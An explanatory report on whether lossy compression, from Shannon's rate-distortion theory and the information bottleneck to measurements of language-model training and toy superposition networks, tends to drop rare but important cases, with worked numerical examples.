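# Does compression lose rare and important cases? Lossy compression and optimisation pressure in machine learning

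## What a lossy compressor keeps and what it drops

Data compression rewrites information in fewer symbols. Engineers count the symbols in bits. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so two bits can distinguish four possibilities and ten bits can distinguish 1,024. Lossless compression keeps everything needed to recover the original exactly. Lossy compression usually gives a much shorter description, but only an approximation of the original can be recovered from it. An MP3 file leaves out sound frequencies that people typically cannot hear, and a JPEG image leaves out colour differences too subtle for the eye.

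A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) treats its training as lossy compression of the training data. That data runs to trillions of word fragments, more language than a person hears in 200 lifetimes. Training turns it into a set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, whose count stays fixed however much text goes in. Developers also compress the models themselves, by deleting weights or storing each one less precisely, so that they run on cheaper hardware. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks step by step, compress their working history by replacing it with a summary when it becomes too long for them to take in at once.

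A lossy compressor works under a size limit and is usually judged by its average error over many cases. A one-in-a-million case barely changes that average, however much harm an error on it would do. This is why people suspect that lossy compression systematically loses rare but important cases. A case's rarity is separate from its importance, which is how much harm an error does when the case occurs. A patient's penicillin allergy is relevant to few visits to the doctor, but at one of them it may decide whether the patient lives. The colour of the waiting room chairs is also relevant to few visits, and getting it wrong does no harm. A score that weights all errors equally treats a mistake about the allergy the same as a mistake about the chairs.

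### Lossless codes give rare events longer codewords

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, Claude Shannon asked how few bits a sender needs to transmit the output of a source, meaning anything that emits symbols with known probabilities. One of his examples is a source that emits four letters. Two bits per letter are enough to tell them apart, but Shannon's code uses fewer on average by giving likelier letters shorter codewords.

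| Letter | Probability | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 |

The average falls to 1.75 bits per letter. C takes three times as many bits as A, but the decoder recovers it just as exactly. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the string 011010 can only be decoded as A, C, B.

A message with probability p generally gets a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits, so an event with a chance of one in 1,000 needs about ten. Those ten bits are sent only once in 1,000 messages, so the event adds only about 0.01 bits per message on average. The average codeword length over all messages, −Σ p log₂ p, is the entropy of the source, and no lossless code can have a lower average. For a source with one rare symbol and one common symbol, Shannon gives the approximation p log₂(e/p), where e is about 2.718. At p = 0.001, this is 0.0114 bits per symbol,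 or about 11.4 bits for a run of 1,000 symbols. He also describes a code that comes close to this, which sends a special marker for the rare symbol and then the number of common symbols before the next rare one.

Shannon's proof that such codes exist shows the same thing on a larger scale. Very long messages fall into a likely group and an unlikely group, and the total probability of the unlikely group shrinks towards zero as the messages get longer. Shannon keeps the unlikely messages by giving them longer codewords with a start and stop signal around them, and the average length hardly changes. Rarity by itself therefore makes a message's description longer but does not cause the message to be lost.

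### Rate, distortion and the function R(D)

A lossy code makes errors, so its designer has to decide how much each error matters. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of a standard textbook, define a distortion measure d(x, x̂) as how bad it is to represent the symbol x by the symbol x̂. For yes-or-no data, d is usually 0 for a correct symbol and 1 for a wrong one. For quantities such as a voltage, it is usually the squared difference. The distortion D of a code is the average of d, weighted by the probability of each case. The rate R is the average number of bits per symbol that the compressed description keeps about the original.

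The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate at which any code can hold the average distortion to D. Formally,

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all rules for choosing X̂ given X that satisfy E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

Here I(X; X̂), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which the reproduction X̂ reduces uncertainty about the original X, and E stands for the average. Conklin and colleagues use a related function, the information bottleneck, in which a description is useful to the extent that it predicts something else.

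The main theorem of rate-distortion theory is that no code can use fewer bits per symbol than R(D) while keeping the average distortion within D, and that some codes come arbitrarily close to this limit. Those codes encode long runs of symbols together, so they can average a fraction of a bit per symbol, such as 919 bits for 1,000 symbols. Encoding symbols together helps even when they are independent. With one bit for a single normally distributed value, a simple code records whether the value is above or below the mean, which leaves an average squared error of 36% of the variance. Encoding long runs at one bit per value can bring the error down to about 25%.

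R(D) never rises as D grows, and its curve is convex, so the first bits remove a great deal of error and later bits remove less and less. For a yes-or-no source whose "yes" has probability p, at most one half, Cover and Thomas derive

R(D) = H(p) − H(D) when D is below p, and zero otherwise,

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no source with probability p. The zero has a plain meaning. Once the designer tolerates errors as often as "yes" occurs, the cheapest code sends nothing and the decoder fills in "no" every time.

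For a fair source with 1% errors, the formula gives 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits. Shannon uses the same numbers for a noisy telegraph line that carries 1,000 fair binary digits a second and gets one in 100 wrong. The line delivers 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which ten digits are wrong.

### Two flags on one budget

The effect on rare events appears once two sources share a limited number of bits. The example here is this report's own calculation from the formula above. A monitoring system records two independent yes-or-no flags at every time step. The common flag is "yes" with probability 0.5, and the rare flag is "yes" with probability 0.001. The designer counts errors on either flag equally and wants the fewest errors for the bits available.

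Suppose the best code uses 0.919 bits per step on the common flag and gets it wrong 1% of the time. The rare flag then gets zero bits, and the decoder outputs "no" for it at every step, which is right 99.9% of the time. Over a million steps, the decoder gets the common flag wrong about 10,000 times and the rare flag wrong only about 1,000 times, but those 1,000 errors are all the steps where the rare flag was "yes".

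The reason is that removing one more error takes more bits on the rare flag than on the common one. The slope of R(D) gives the number of bits as log₂((1 − D)/D). On the common flag, at 1% errors, this is log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. On the rare flag, starting from a constant "no", it is at least log₂ 999, or about 10 bits. Spare bits therefore remove more errors on the common flag, and the rare flag gets none until the common flag's error rate has also fallen to 0.1%, at a total of 0.989 bits per step. A lossless record of both flags takes only slightly more, 1.011 bits per step.

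If errors on the rare flag are weighted more heavily than errors on the common flag, the rare flag starts to receive bits once the weight exceeds about 1.5 (10 divided by 6.6). This threshold hardly changes if the extra weight applies to a missed "yes" but not to a false alarm. At weight 10, the best code makes about one error on the rare flag in 10²⁰ steps and uses about 0.011 bits per step to do so.

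The designer can keep the rare flag without increasing the total size. If the total stays at 0.919 bits, the 0.011 bits for the rare flag have to come from the common flag, whose error rate rises from 1% to a little under 1.2%. Over a million steps, this code makes roughly 1,750 more errors on the common flag but keeps all 1,000 rare events, so it is worse by about 750 errors if all errors count equally. The size limit made some loss unavoidable, but which flag lost information depended on the weight given to each kind of error.

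### The general rule: reverse water-filling

With more than two components the same reasoning applies, and it takes its neatest form for quantities with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Let such a quantity have variance σ², the average squared distance from its mean. Under squared error, Cover and Thomas show, its rate-distortion function is

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) when D is at most σ², and zero otherwise.

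Each further bit cuts the expected squared error to a quarter. For several independent Gaussian quantities with variances σᵢ², the best code fixes one level λ for all of them and sets

Dᵢ = min(λ, σᵢ²) and Rᵢ = max(0, ½ log₂(σᵢ²/λ)).

Textbooks illustrate reverse water-filling by drawing the variances as columns and λ as a water level across them. The code captures the variance above the water level and leaves the variance below it as error. A smaller budget raises the level, which submerges the shortest columns first. With variances of 16, 4 and 0.5 and the level at 1, the three quantities get 2 bits, 1 bit and 0 bits.

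When the encoder assigns no bits to a quantity, the decoder fills in the quantity's mean. Nothing in the output marks the value as filled in or uncertain. If the quantity varies little, the mean is nearly always close to the true value.

An event that happens with probability p and adds an amount a to a reading contributes a variance of p(1 − p)a². For a fixed a, this approaches zero as the event gets rarer. The two flags, where a is 1, have variances of 0.25 and about 0.001. Flags don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so the Gaussian formula doesn't give their exact rates, but the rare flag is still dropped first. A rare event can be kept if it is large enough. An event with a chance of one in 1,000 and a size of 100 has a variance of about 10, forty times that of the common flag. Squared error therefore accounts for an event's size in the data's units, but that size may not match its importance.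 The word "not", for example, has only three letters but can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

A designer who knows which quantities matter can multiply each squared error by a weight wᵢ. The rule then compares wᵢσᵢ² with the level. If the quantity with variance 0.5 has a weight of 4, its weighted variance is 2, which is above a level of 1, so it now gets half a bit.

### Importance in the theory

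Weights of this kind have been part of the theory since Shannon's 1948 paper, which scores a system by a function that measures how undesirable it is to receive y when the sender transmitted x. One of its examples weights errors at some frequencies of a signal more than at others. Shannon remarks that, for discrete symbols, the theory had "tacitly assumed" a score based on how often errors occur. His *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (1959) puts the penalties in a table, with one entry for each way of mistaking one letter for another. A designer could enter 1 for a false fire alarm and 10,000 for a missed fire. *Rate-distortion Theory with Non-finite Distortion Measures* (2014) lets some entries be infinite, so that the code may never make those errors.

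Unless the penalty for an error is infinite, the score is still an average, so a large penalty on a rare symbol is multiplied by that symbol's low probability. Cover and Thomas note that one could instead judge a code by the symbol it reproduces worst, but their theory does not apply directly to that case.

The theory provides no way to find the weights. Shannon set the question aside on his first page, where he calls the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, notes that Shannon and his co-author Warren Weaver sorted communication in 1949 into three levels: how accurately the symbols arrive, how precisely they convey the meaning, and how well the meaning affects conduct. Shannon's theory covers the first level, but the harm a mistake does to the person who acts on it belongs to the third.

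Entropy is blind in the same way. Kelbert, Stuhl and Suhov (2017), in *Weighted entropy*, compare two pieces of news, one about severe weather far away and one about a tree that has fallen on cars near your own parking lot. If both events are equally improbable, both carry the same number of bits, and yet the fallen tree is worth more to you. Their remedy is a weighted entropy,

h = −Σ φ(x) p(x) log p(x),

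where φ(x) is the value of the outcome x. The idea goes back to Belis and Guiaşu in 1968. As *On Weighted Generalized Entropy for Double Truncated Distribution* (2020) relates, they held that an event removes two uncertainties when it occurs, a quantitative one tied to its probability and a qualitative one tied to its usefulness for some goal. Weighted entropy changes the score and leaves the bill alone, since a lossless code for the two pieces of news still needs the same number of bits. A designer who wants a lossy code to keep the fallen tree has to put the weight into the distortion measure.

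### Reporting an event and storing a fact

In the flags example, a modest weight was enough to preserve the rare events because the code reports events as they happen. A memory works differently, as a second calculation made for this report shows.

An office assistant can store 20 bits and must answer questions about three three-digit access codes. Each code takes about 10 bits, and part of a code is useless, so the assistant can store only two. One question in ten is about the door code, one in 1,000 is about the copier code, and one in 100,000 is about the gas shutoff code. A wrong answer about the gas code does 1,000 times as much harm as one about either of the others.

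| Code | Share of questions | Importance | Share × importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Copier | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Gas | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Ranking the codes by frequency keeps the door and copier codes and drops the gas code. The assistant then fails about 10 times in a million questions, causing 10,000 units of harm in total. Ranking by frequency times importance keeps the gas code instead of the copier code. The assistant then fails about 1,000 times in a million, but the total harm falls to 1,000 units. Choosing between the two memories by their share of correct answers would therefore select the more harmful one.

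The gas code displaces the copier code only when its weight exceeds 100, the full ratio between their frequencies. The rare flag needed a weight of about 1.5 against a common flag that read "yes" 500 times as often. The difference arises because a report uses bits when the event happens, so rarity lowers the average number of bits almost as fast as it lowers the average benefit, leaving the rare event with only a logarithmic disadvantage. Reporting an event with a chance of one in 100,000 takes about 17 bits when it happens and less than 0.0002 bits on average. A stored fact occupies its 10 bits even during questions that don't concern it, so rarity lowers its benefit without reducing the space it takes.

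Even a short message depends on a table of codewords that sender and receiver must both hold beforehand. Shannon's averages include only the bits sent, not this table. The table has an entry for every rare symbol, whether or not that symbol is ever sent.

Neural networks have something of both. Their activations, the values computed afresh for each input, resemble reports because a rare signal takes up room only on the inputs where it appears. Their weights resemble the office memory, and researchers measure the capacity of those weights in bits per parameter (a parameter is one adjustable number). A summary of an agent's history is also a store, since the agent has to write it before anyone knows which detail the next step will need.

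### The claim as an argument

The suspicion that compression loses rare and important cases can now take the form of an argument with three premises.

1. The budget binds: the system has less room than a complete record would need.
2. Frequency sets value: the objective averages over cases, and each case counts as often as it occurs.
3. Importance is missing from the objective: an error of a given kind costs the same whether much or little depends on it.

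If all three hold, a system that performs well on its objective drops rare cases first, whether they are important or trivial. Common cases are safe under this argument, regardless of their importance.

Each premise can fail. A bigger budget may prevent the loss without any change to the objective. The office assistant keeps all three codes with 30 bits, and both flags survive at 1.011 bits per step. Developers can break the link between frequency and value by repeating rare cases in the training data or by judging a system on its worst case. They can also make the objective account for importance by giving important errors more weight, provided that somebody knows which errors those are.

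The argument also assumes that the compressor uses its capacity optimally, which training does not guarantee. In the two examples, a dropped flag or code cannot be recovered because no bits are kept for it. A trained network may still store a fact but fail to produce it when asked, and more capacity would not necessarily fix that. A wrong answer about a rare case is therefore not enough to confirm the claim. Confirming it requires showing that the information is gone and that the size limit or the objective caused the loss, and measuring both how serious the error is and how rare the case is.

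## A language model's training measured against the information bottleneck

In rate-distortion theory, someone must specify how bad each error is. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed deriving this from data. The designer chooses a second variable, Y, and a detail of the original, X, is relevant to the extent that it helps predict Y. If X is a recording of speech, Y might be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and a summary that is useful for predicting one may be useless for the other.

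The method weighs two amounts of mutual information against each other. For an original X and its compressed description Z,

I(X; Z) = Σ p(x, z) log₂ [p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z))] = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. The mutual information is zero if Z is unrelated to X, and it equals the whole entropy of X if Z determines X exactly. The information bottleneck is the rule for turning X into Z that minimises

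I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y).

The first term is the rate. The second is the number of bits that the description provides about Y, and β is the weight given to them. At β = 12, for instance, the designer will keep up to 12 bits about X to gain one bit about Y. At β = 0 the best description maps every input to the same point, and as β grows it keeps finer detail. There is no benefit to keeping any detail until β exceeds 1, because Z cannot hold more bits about Y than it holds about X.

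This is still rate-distortion theory, with loss of relevance as the measure of error. In the optimal solution, an input x gets the description z with a probability proportional to p(z) exp(−βD), where

D = Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p(y|z)], summed over the values of Y.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how much a prediction of Y made from the description differs from one made from the full input. Its average is I(X; Y) − I(Z; Y), the information about Y that the description has lost. Two inputs that lead to the same prediction can therefore share a description without any loss of information about Y, even if they differ in other ways.

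### A rare label and an unreliable warning sign

Let X be a patient's record and let Y be whether the patient has a condition that affects one person in 1,000. If the record states the diagnosis, copying it into the description adds an average of 0.0114 bits per record and provides 0.0114 bits about Y. Copying the diagnosis is therefore better than omitting it whenever β exceeds 1. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that if the input fully determines the label, a copy of the label is an optimal description at every β above 1, however rare the label is.

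Suppose the record contains only a warning sign. The sign appears in 1% of records, a tenth of the patients with the sign have the condition, and nobody else has it. Copying the sign takes 0.081 bits and gives 0.0067 bits of information about the condition, so copying it is better than discarding it only if β is above about 12. The table separately varies how common the sign is and what share of patients with it have the condition.

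| Share of records with the sign | Chance of the condition, given the sign | Bits the copy costs | Bits it yields about Y | Copying pays above β of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | certain | 0.0114 | 0.0114 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 2 | 0.081 | 0.035 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 0.081 | 0.0067 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 0.0114 | 0.0010 | 11.4 |

Making the sign and the condition ten times rarer lowers the threshold very slightly, while making the sign less reliable changes it a great deal. The bottleneck discards cues that are usually false alarms, and these include many warnings of rare dangers.

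A blurred copy of the sign, which costs fewer bits, starts to pay a little earlier. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, give a condition under which some trace of the input is worth keeping. For any group of inputs Ω, it is enough that β exceeds

(1/p(Ω) − 1) / (E[p(y|Ω)/p(y)] − 1),

where the average runs over the labels found in the group. For the records with the warning sign this is 99/9.81, or about 10. For records that state the diagnosis it is 999/999, or 1, because the rarity of the group and the rarity of the label cancel. Wu and colleagues also trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping a fifth of the training labels at random. Below β = 3.25 the networks did no better than guessing, and just above it their accuracy rose sharply.

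In the two-flag example, the best code dropped the rare flag because all errors counted equally. The bottleneck gives a different result when the number of bits is fixed instead of β. If Y is the pair of flags and the score is mutual information, a code that drops the rare flag scores the same as one that keeps it, because each bit used on either flag gives exactly one bit about Y. Kolchinsky and colleagues saw such ties in practice when they made a network compress ten kinds of handwritten digit into fewer groups. One run put eight of the digits together and left 1 and 7 on their own, and other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently.

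Like entropy, mutual information is the same whether the condition is fatal or harmless, so the choice of Y is the only way to account for importance. For example, a designer might make Y the treatment the patient needs instead of the next word in the notes.

### The dispute over compression phases

Ordinary training has no term that rewards compression. Most classifiers and language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. As Kolchinsky and colleagues point out, minimising this loss raises a lower bound on the information about Y but does not constrain the information about X. If a network compresses anyway, the cause must be its architecture or the way it learns.

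Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks compress their input during training. Their networks were small, with up to seven hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 12 units or fewer, and classified 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits. To measure mutual information, they sorted each unit's activation into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred with each pattern and each label. They repeated the training from 50 random starting points. The layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. They attributed this second phase to the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using a small sample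 of the data at a time. They believed that the compression explained why deep networks do well on new examples.

When the network was trained on 85% of the patterns, its layers mostly kept gaining information about the label during the second phase. When it was trained on only 5%, they lost a significant part of that information, so compression removed both relevant and irrelevant information. A network also sees few examples of a rare kind of case, even in a large dataset. But all 4,096 patterns in this experiment were equally likely, so it could not show whether a network treats rare inputs worse than common ones.

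Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases and then changed the activation function, the formula that turns a unit's total input into its output. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. As training increases the weights, most activations end up near these two values and fall into two of the 30 bins, so the measured information shrinks towards one bit per unit. With the commonly used ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the measured information about the input only rose. The second phase also appeared in tanh networks trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the jitter that was thought to cause it. Some networks did well on new examples without compressing, while others compressed and did badly.

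A deeper objection is that a falling estimate of mutual information does not establish that a network without internal noise has lost information. In such a network, different inputs generally produce different activations, if only in a distant decimal place, and the true mutual information between continuous inputs and activations is infinite. Sorting the activations into bins gives a finite estimate, but the network itself does not use the bins. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) added noise to networks so that the mutual information had a definite value, and traced its fall to clustering, in which training moves the activations for inputs of the same class closer together. The binned estimates from ordinary networks had been tracking this clustering, and inputs whose activations lie close together may still be distinguishable.

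One part of the original idea survived, which is that networks can learn to discard information that never helps prediction. Saxe and colleagues gave a network 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that were pure noise. The network's total information about the input rose throughout training. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose early on, then fell while the network was still learning from the other 30. Networks can therefore discard irrelevant information without a separate phase and without becoming more compressed overall.

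### Measuring OLMo2 as it trains

Conklin and colleagues studied the same question in large language models. In their analysis, X is the text a model has processed up to some point, Y is the text that follows, and Z is the model's activations at that point. Their largest model has 64 layers, each with 5,120 values per token (a word or piece of a word). The binning method of 2017 would need an impractical amount of memory for a model that size, so they used a less demanding method called soft entropy, from Conklin's earlier work.

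The method treats a token's activations at one layer as an arrow and keeps only its direction. It compares that direction with 100 randomly chosen reference directions and turns the similarities into 100 shares that add up to one. Averaging the shares over all tokens gives a distribution whose entropy is high if the model spreads its activations widely. Conklin and colleagues then compute the same entropy for each group of tokens with the same label, for example all occurrences of one word. They estimate I(X; Z) by subtracting the average entropy within groups from the overall entropy, then average the result over the layers. Labelling the tokens by what comes next gives the estimate of I(Y; Z).

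Complete contexts make poor labels because many occur only once. The labels therefore cover one to four tokens ending with the current one, and the same number of tokens after it. The sample was 10,000 passages from C4, a broad crawl of the web.

Conklin and colleagues mainly studied OLMo2 7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. Early on, its activations gained information about both the preceding and the following text. As its prediction loss began to level off, the one-token estimate of input information fell slowly while output information held steady, so the ratio I(Y; Z)/I(X; Z), which they call optimality, moved towards 1. The ratio came closest to 1 for longer contexts, but output information also fell for those contexts, so by this measure later training removed some predictive information too. Conklin and colleagues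 suggest that preceding and following passages are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other. The four-token estimates are also noisy, because few four-token sequences recur in the sample.

A ratio of 1 is a looser standard than "optimality" implies. It means that every bit kept about the input is also a bit about the output, and there may be no description that achieves this. In the warning-sign example, copying the sign has a ratio of about 0.08, and even the best possible description has a ratio near 0.1. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their straight line is looser than the true bottleneck limit, which they could not compute for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens.

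A model can also reach the line while holding very little information. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the open models they compared ended training with at most 0.15 of one-token input information. In the largest case they could compute, the information shared by input and output was 0.7. The ratio therefore does not show how much predictive information a model lacks, or whether the missing information concerns rare or common patterns.

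The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 followed the same path as the 7B model, but the 1B model stopped approaching the line after the first phase, wavered and drifted slowly away. Unexpectedly, smaller capacity led to a less efficient description, with more of it devoted to the current token and less to the surrounding context. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family, behaved similarly.

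Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below seven billion parameters struggle to compress, but in the Pythia family the 1.4B model compressed while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with four trillion for the OLMo2 1B model. The amount of training text relative to model size probably matters more than any fixed size threshold.

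Across 47 open models from six families, the ratio for one-token labels correlated with average performance on six benchmarks at r = 0.52. Models with less input information tended to score better (r = −0.38), while output information alone had almost no correlation with scores (r = 0.08). The strongest correlation, 0.76, was with "preference information", the extent to which a model's activations distinguish answers that human raters preferred from answers they rejected. The compression ratio did not predict how well models followed precise instructions, such as a word limit (r = 0.07), but preference information had some predictive value (r = 0.39). Because these finished models differ in data and training recipe as well as in compression, the correlations cannot show that compressing more would improve a given model. They do suggest that the kind of information a model keeps matters at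 least as much as how efficiently it keeps it.

### What the estimate can register about rare cases

Each label counts towards the mutual information in proportion to its frequency. Word frequencies in any language are extremely uneven, so a few very common patterns probably drive the result, as Conklin and colleagues observe. They repeated the OLMo2 analysis with every label weighted equally and found the same two phases at all three sizes. The most common words alone therefore do not produce the pattern. But large losses on some labels can still go unnoticed in an equal average over thousands, and the average does not show which distinctions survived for a rare word.

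The short contexts are a more serious limitation. Whether a dose is dangerous may depend on an allergy mentioned 200 tokens earlier. The models read passages of up to 512 tokens, but a four-token label cannot distinguish a patient with the allergy from one without it. The analysis therefore leaves any trace of the allergy in the activations unexplained.

The estimator is also coarse. It describes activations with thousands of dimensions by their similarity to 100 directions, so a distinction that shifts the activations slightly on a few inputs barely changes the estimate. It also ignores the length of the activation vectors, and Conklin and colleagues cite work suggesting that length mainly encodes how frequent a word is. The finding of Goldfeld and colleagues applies here too, so a lower estimate may mean that activations have moved closer together while remaining distinguishable. Conklin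 and colleagues use the estimates only to compare models on the same data, and don't claim to measure a model's true entropy.

Above all, the estimates cover a model's activations, not its weights. The title *Learning is Forgetting* refers to the training data, but a model could represent every detail of the current passage without retaining a fact that appeared once in its training data, or retain that fact but lose details of the passage. Testing what a model retains from training requires questions about facts whose frequency in the training data is known.

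### Details that survive to the output

Probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read one particular detail from a model's activations, give more direct evidence of what activations retain. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave pictures to three models that handle both images and text, and asked for a one-word answer to whether each picture contained a certain object. Some pictures were photographs and others were artificial scenes of three to ten coloured shapes. A perfect bottleneck for this question would keep only the yes-or-no answer.

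In the artificial scenes, probes on the best layer recovered the colour, size and material of the object in question, the colours of the other objects, and how many there were. Only the object's position was difficult to recover. The models turn their last layer into logits, one score for each token that could come next. The two highest scores, for "yes" and "no", mainly reflected things that could change the answer, such as blur in the picture. Longer lists of scores reliably revealed details of the object that the question did not mention, and to some extent details of the background. So a good deal of information that the task did not need had passed through every layer.

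This fits poorly with the idea that a model steadily discards irrelevant input. Fedzechkina and colleagues point to the design of transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, instead of replacing what came before, and this tends to preserve earlier information. They also note that a general-purpose model has no fixed Y. The next question might be about the background, so a detail irrelevant to the current answer may be needed later.

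The probes tested for ordinary attributes such as colours and shapes, which appear throughout the test scenes. Their results show that a model can keep unimportant details, but not that it keeps rare ones. A successful probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it.

Transformers also depart from the standard bottleneck theory, which assumes that everything the answer draws from X passes through Z. *Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) takes Z to be a model's reasoning trace, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, and observes that the assumption fails there. Attention gives a transformer access to the original prompt while it writes the answer, so the model can still use a detail missing from the trace. The paper replaces I(Z; Y) with I(Z; Y|X), the information about the answer that the trace adds when the model can still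 read the prompt.

The training method penalises each token of the trace by log₂(1/p) bits, the length a lossless code would give it, where p is the probability that a separate language model assigns to the token. An unusual drug name therefore gets a larger penalty than a stock phrase, and training favours keeping it only if it makes a correct answer more likely. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, a mild version of the penalty shortened the traces by about 24% and raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points. A rival method that pushed traces towards a target length shortened them heavily but lost 13.8 points on one of the benchmarks, a set of contest problems. These scores are averages over whole benchmarks, so they cannot show whether rare details were lost. The model can still look in the prompt for a detail the trace omits, but not after an agent has replaced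 its history with a summary.

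## Small networks with more features than room

Nobody has a complete list of the features a large language model represents, or knows how often each occurs. In a small network trained on artificial data, researchers can choose the features, set how often each occurs and how much it matters, and check which ones the network has kept. The best-known study of this kind is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), by a team mostly at the AI company Anthropic. The team wanted to explain why a single unit in a real network often responds to several unrelated things.

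The input to their network is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature, such as a floppy ear in a picture or a famous person's name in a text. Feature i is absent (xᵢ = 0) with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Sparse features are those that are absent from most inputs. The network squeezes the n numbers into a hidden layer of only m numbers and then rebuilds the input from them:

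h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature has its own column Wᵢ in the matrix W, which gives it a direction in the hidden layer. If the column has length zero, the network has dropped the feature, and the bias b fills in the feature's average value instead. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The researchers set this multiplier by hand, separately from how often the feature occurs.

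Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. With sparser features, it represented the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. With still sparser features, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Superposition is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

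Overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like a slight activation of the features it overlaps with. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes between alternating interference, when only one of two overlapping features is present, and simultaneous interference, when both are. When two features point in opposite directions, alternating interference causes no errors, because the absent feature's signal is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors arise only when both features are present and partly cancel each other. If each feature independently occurs with probability p, both occur together with probability p². Making the features ten times rarer therefore makes simultaneous interference a hundred times rarer, while the benefit of representing each feature falls only about tenfold.

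### Dropped, packed or given a dimension

Elhage and colleagues mapped when each outcome occurs in a small network with two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the frequency of both from 100% down to 1%, training ten networks at each setting. The networks either dropped the second feature, stored both features in opposite directions along the one dimension, or dropped the first and gave the second the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, so the team called the map a phase diagram, like the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam.

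A short calculation reproduces the main boundary. Dropping the second feature costs its importance times its variance, I₂(p/3 − p²/4). Packing the two features as an opposite pair costs (I₁ + I₂)p²/6, because errors occur only when both are present. With I₁ = 1 and I₂ no greater than 1, packing is better when

p < 2I₂ / (1 + 2.5I₂).

If the two features are equally important, packing both in works better than dropping one whenever each occurs in fewer than 57% of inputs. If the second is only a tenth as important as the first, the network still keeps it when each occurs in fewer than 16% of inputs. Sparsity can therefore lead a network to keep a feature that a linear network would drop.

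### When one feature is rarer than the rest

In those experiments all the features were equally sparse, so none was rarer than the others. Elhage and colleagues also started with the pentagon, in which five equally important features were each present in 5% of inputs, and varied how often one of them appeared. When that feature became more common, the others moved away from it, leaving it more room. When it became rarer, they moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

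Jain (2024) found the reverse in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He also packed five features into two dimensions, but gave each its own frequency and repeated every setting from eight random starting points. When all five were equally important, the networks dropped the most frequent features and kept the rarer ones. Jain had not expected this and had no explanation. One reader suggested that frequent features need more room, so a network can fit several rarer ones in their place. Another suggested that the bias can stand in for a feature that is nearly always present.

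A small example shows both effects. It has three equally important features but only one dimension, which can hold either one feature or two features in opposite directions. The table gives the total squared error of each arrangement, calculated with the same formulas as before.

| Arrangement | Frequencies of 90%, 30% and 30% | Frequencies of 9%, 3% and 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the most frequent feature | 0.155 | 0.020 |
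| Pair it with one rarer feature and drop the other | 0.168 | 0.011 |
| Pair the two rarer features and drop the most frequent | 0.128 | 0.028 |

A feature present in 90% of inputs is fairly easy to guess, and it would collide with its partner nearly every time the partner appeared, so the best choice is to drop it. If all three frequencies are divided by ten, collisions almost disappear and the best choice is to drop one of the rare features. So Jain's result probably depends on some features being present in a large share of inputs.

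Most features of language are far rarer than that. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, with at most a few dozen present at a time. When the frequencies differed moderately, the narrow networks tended to keep the frequent features and drop the rare ones, and frequent features took up more of the available dimensions. Making the frequencies more unequal lowered the average error but increased the width needed to represent every feature, so average error can fall even as more features go missing.

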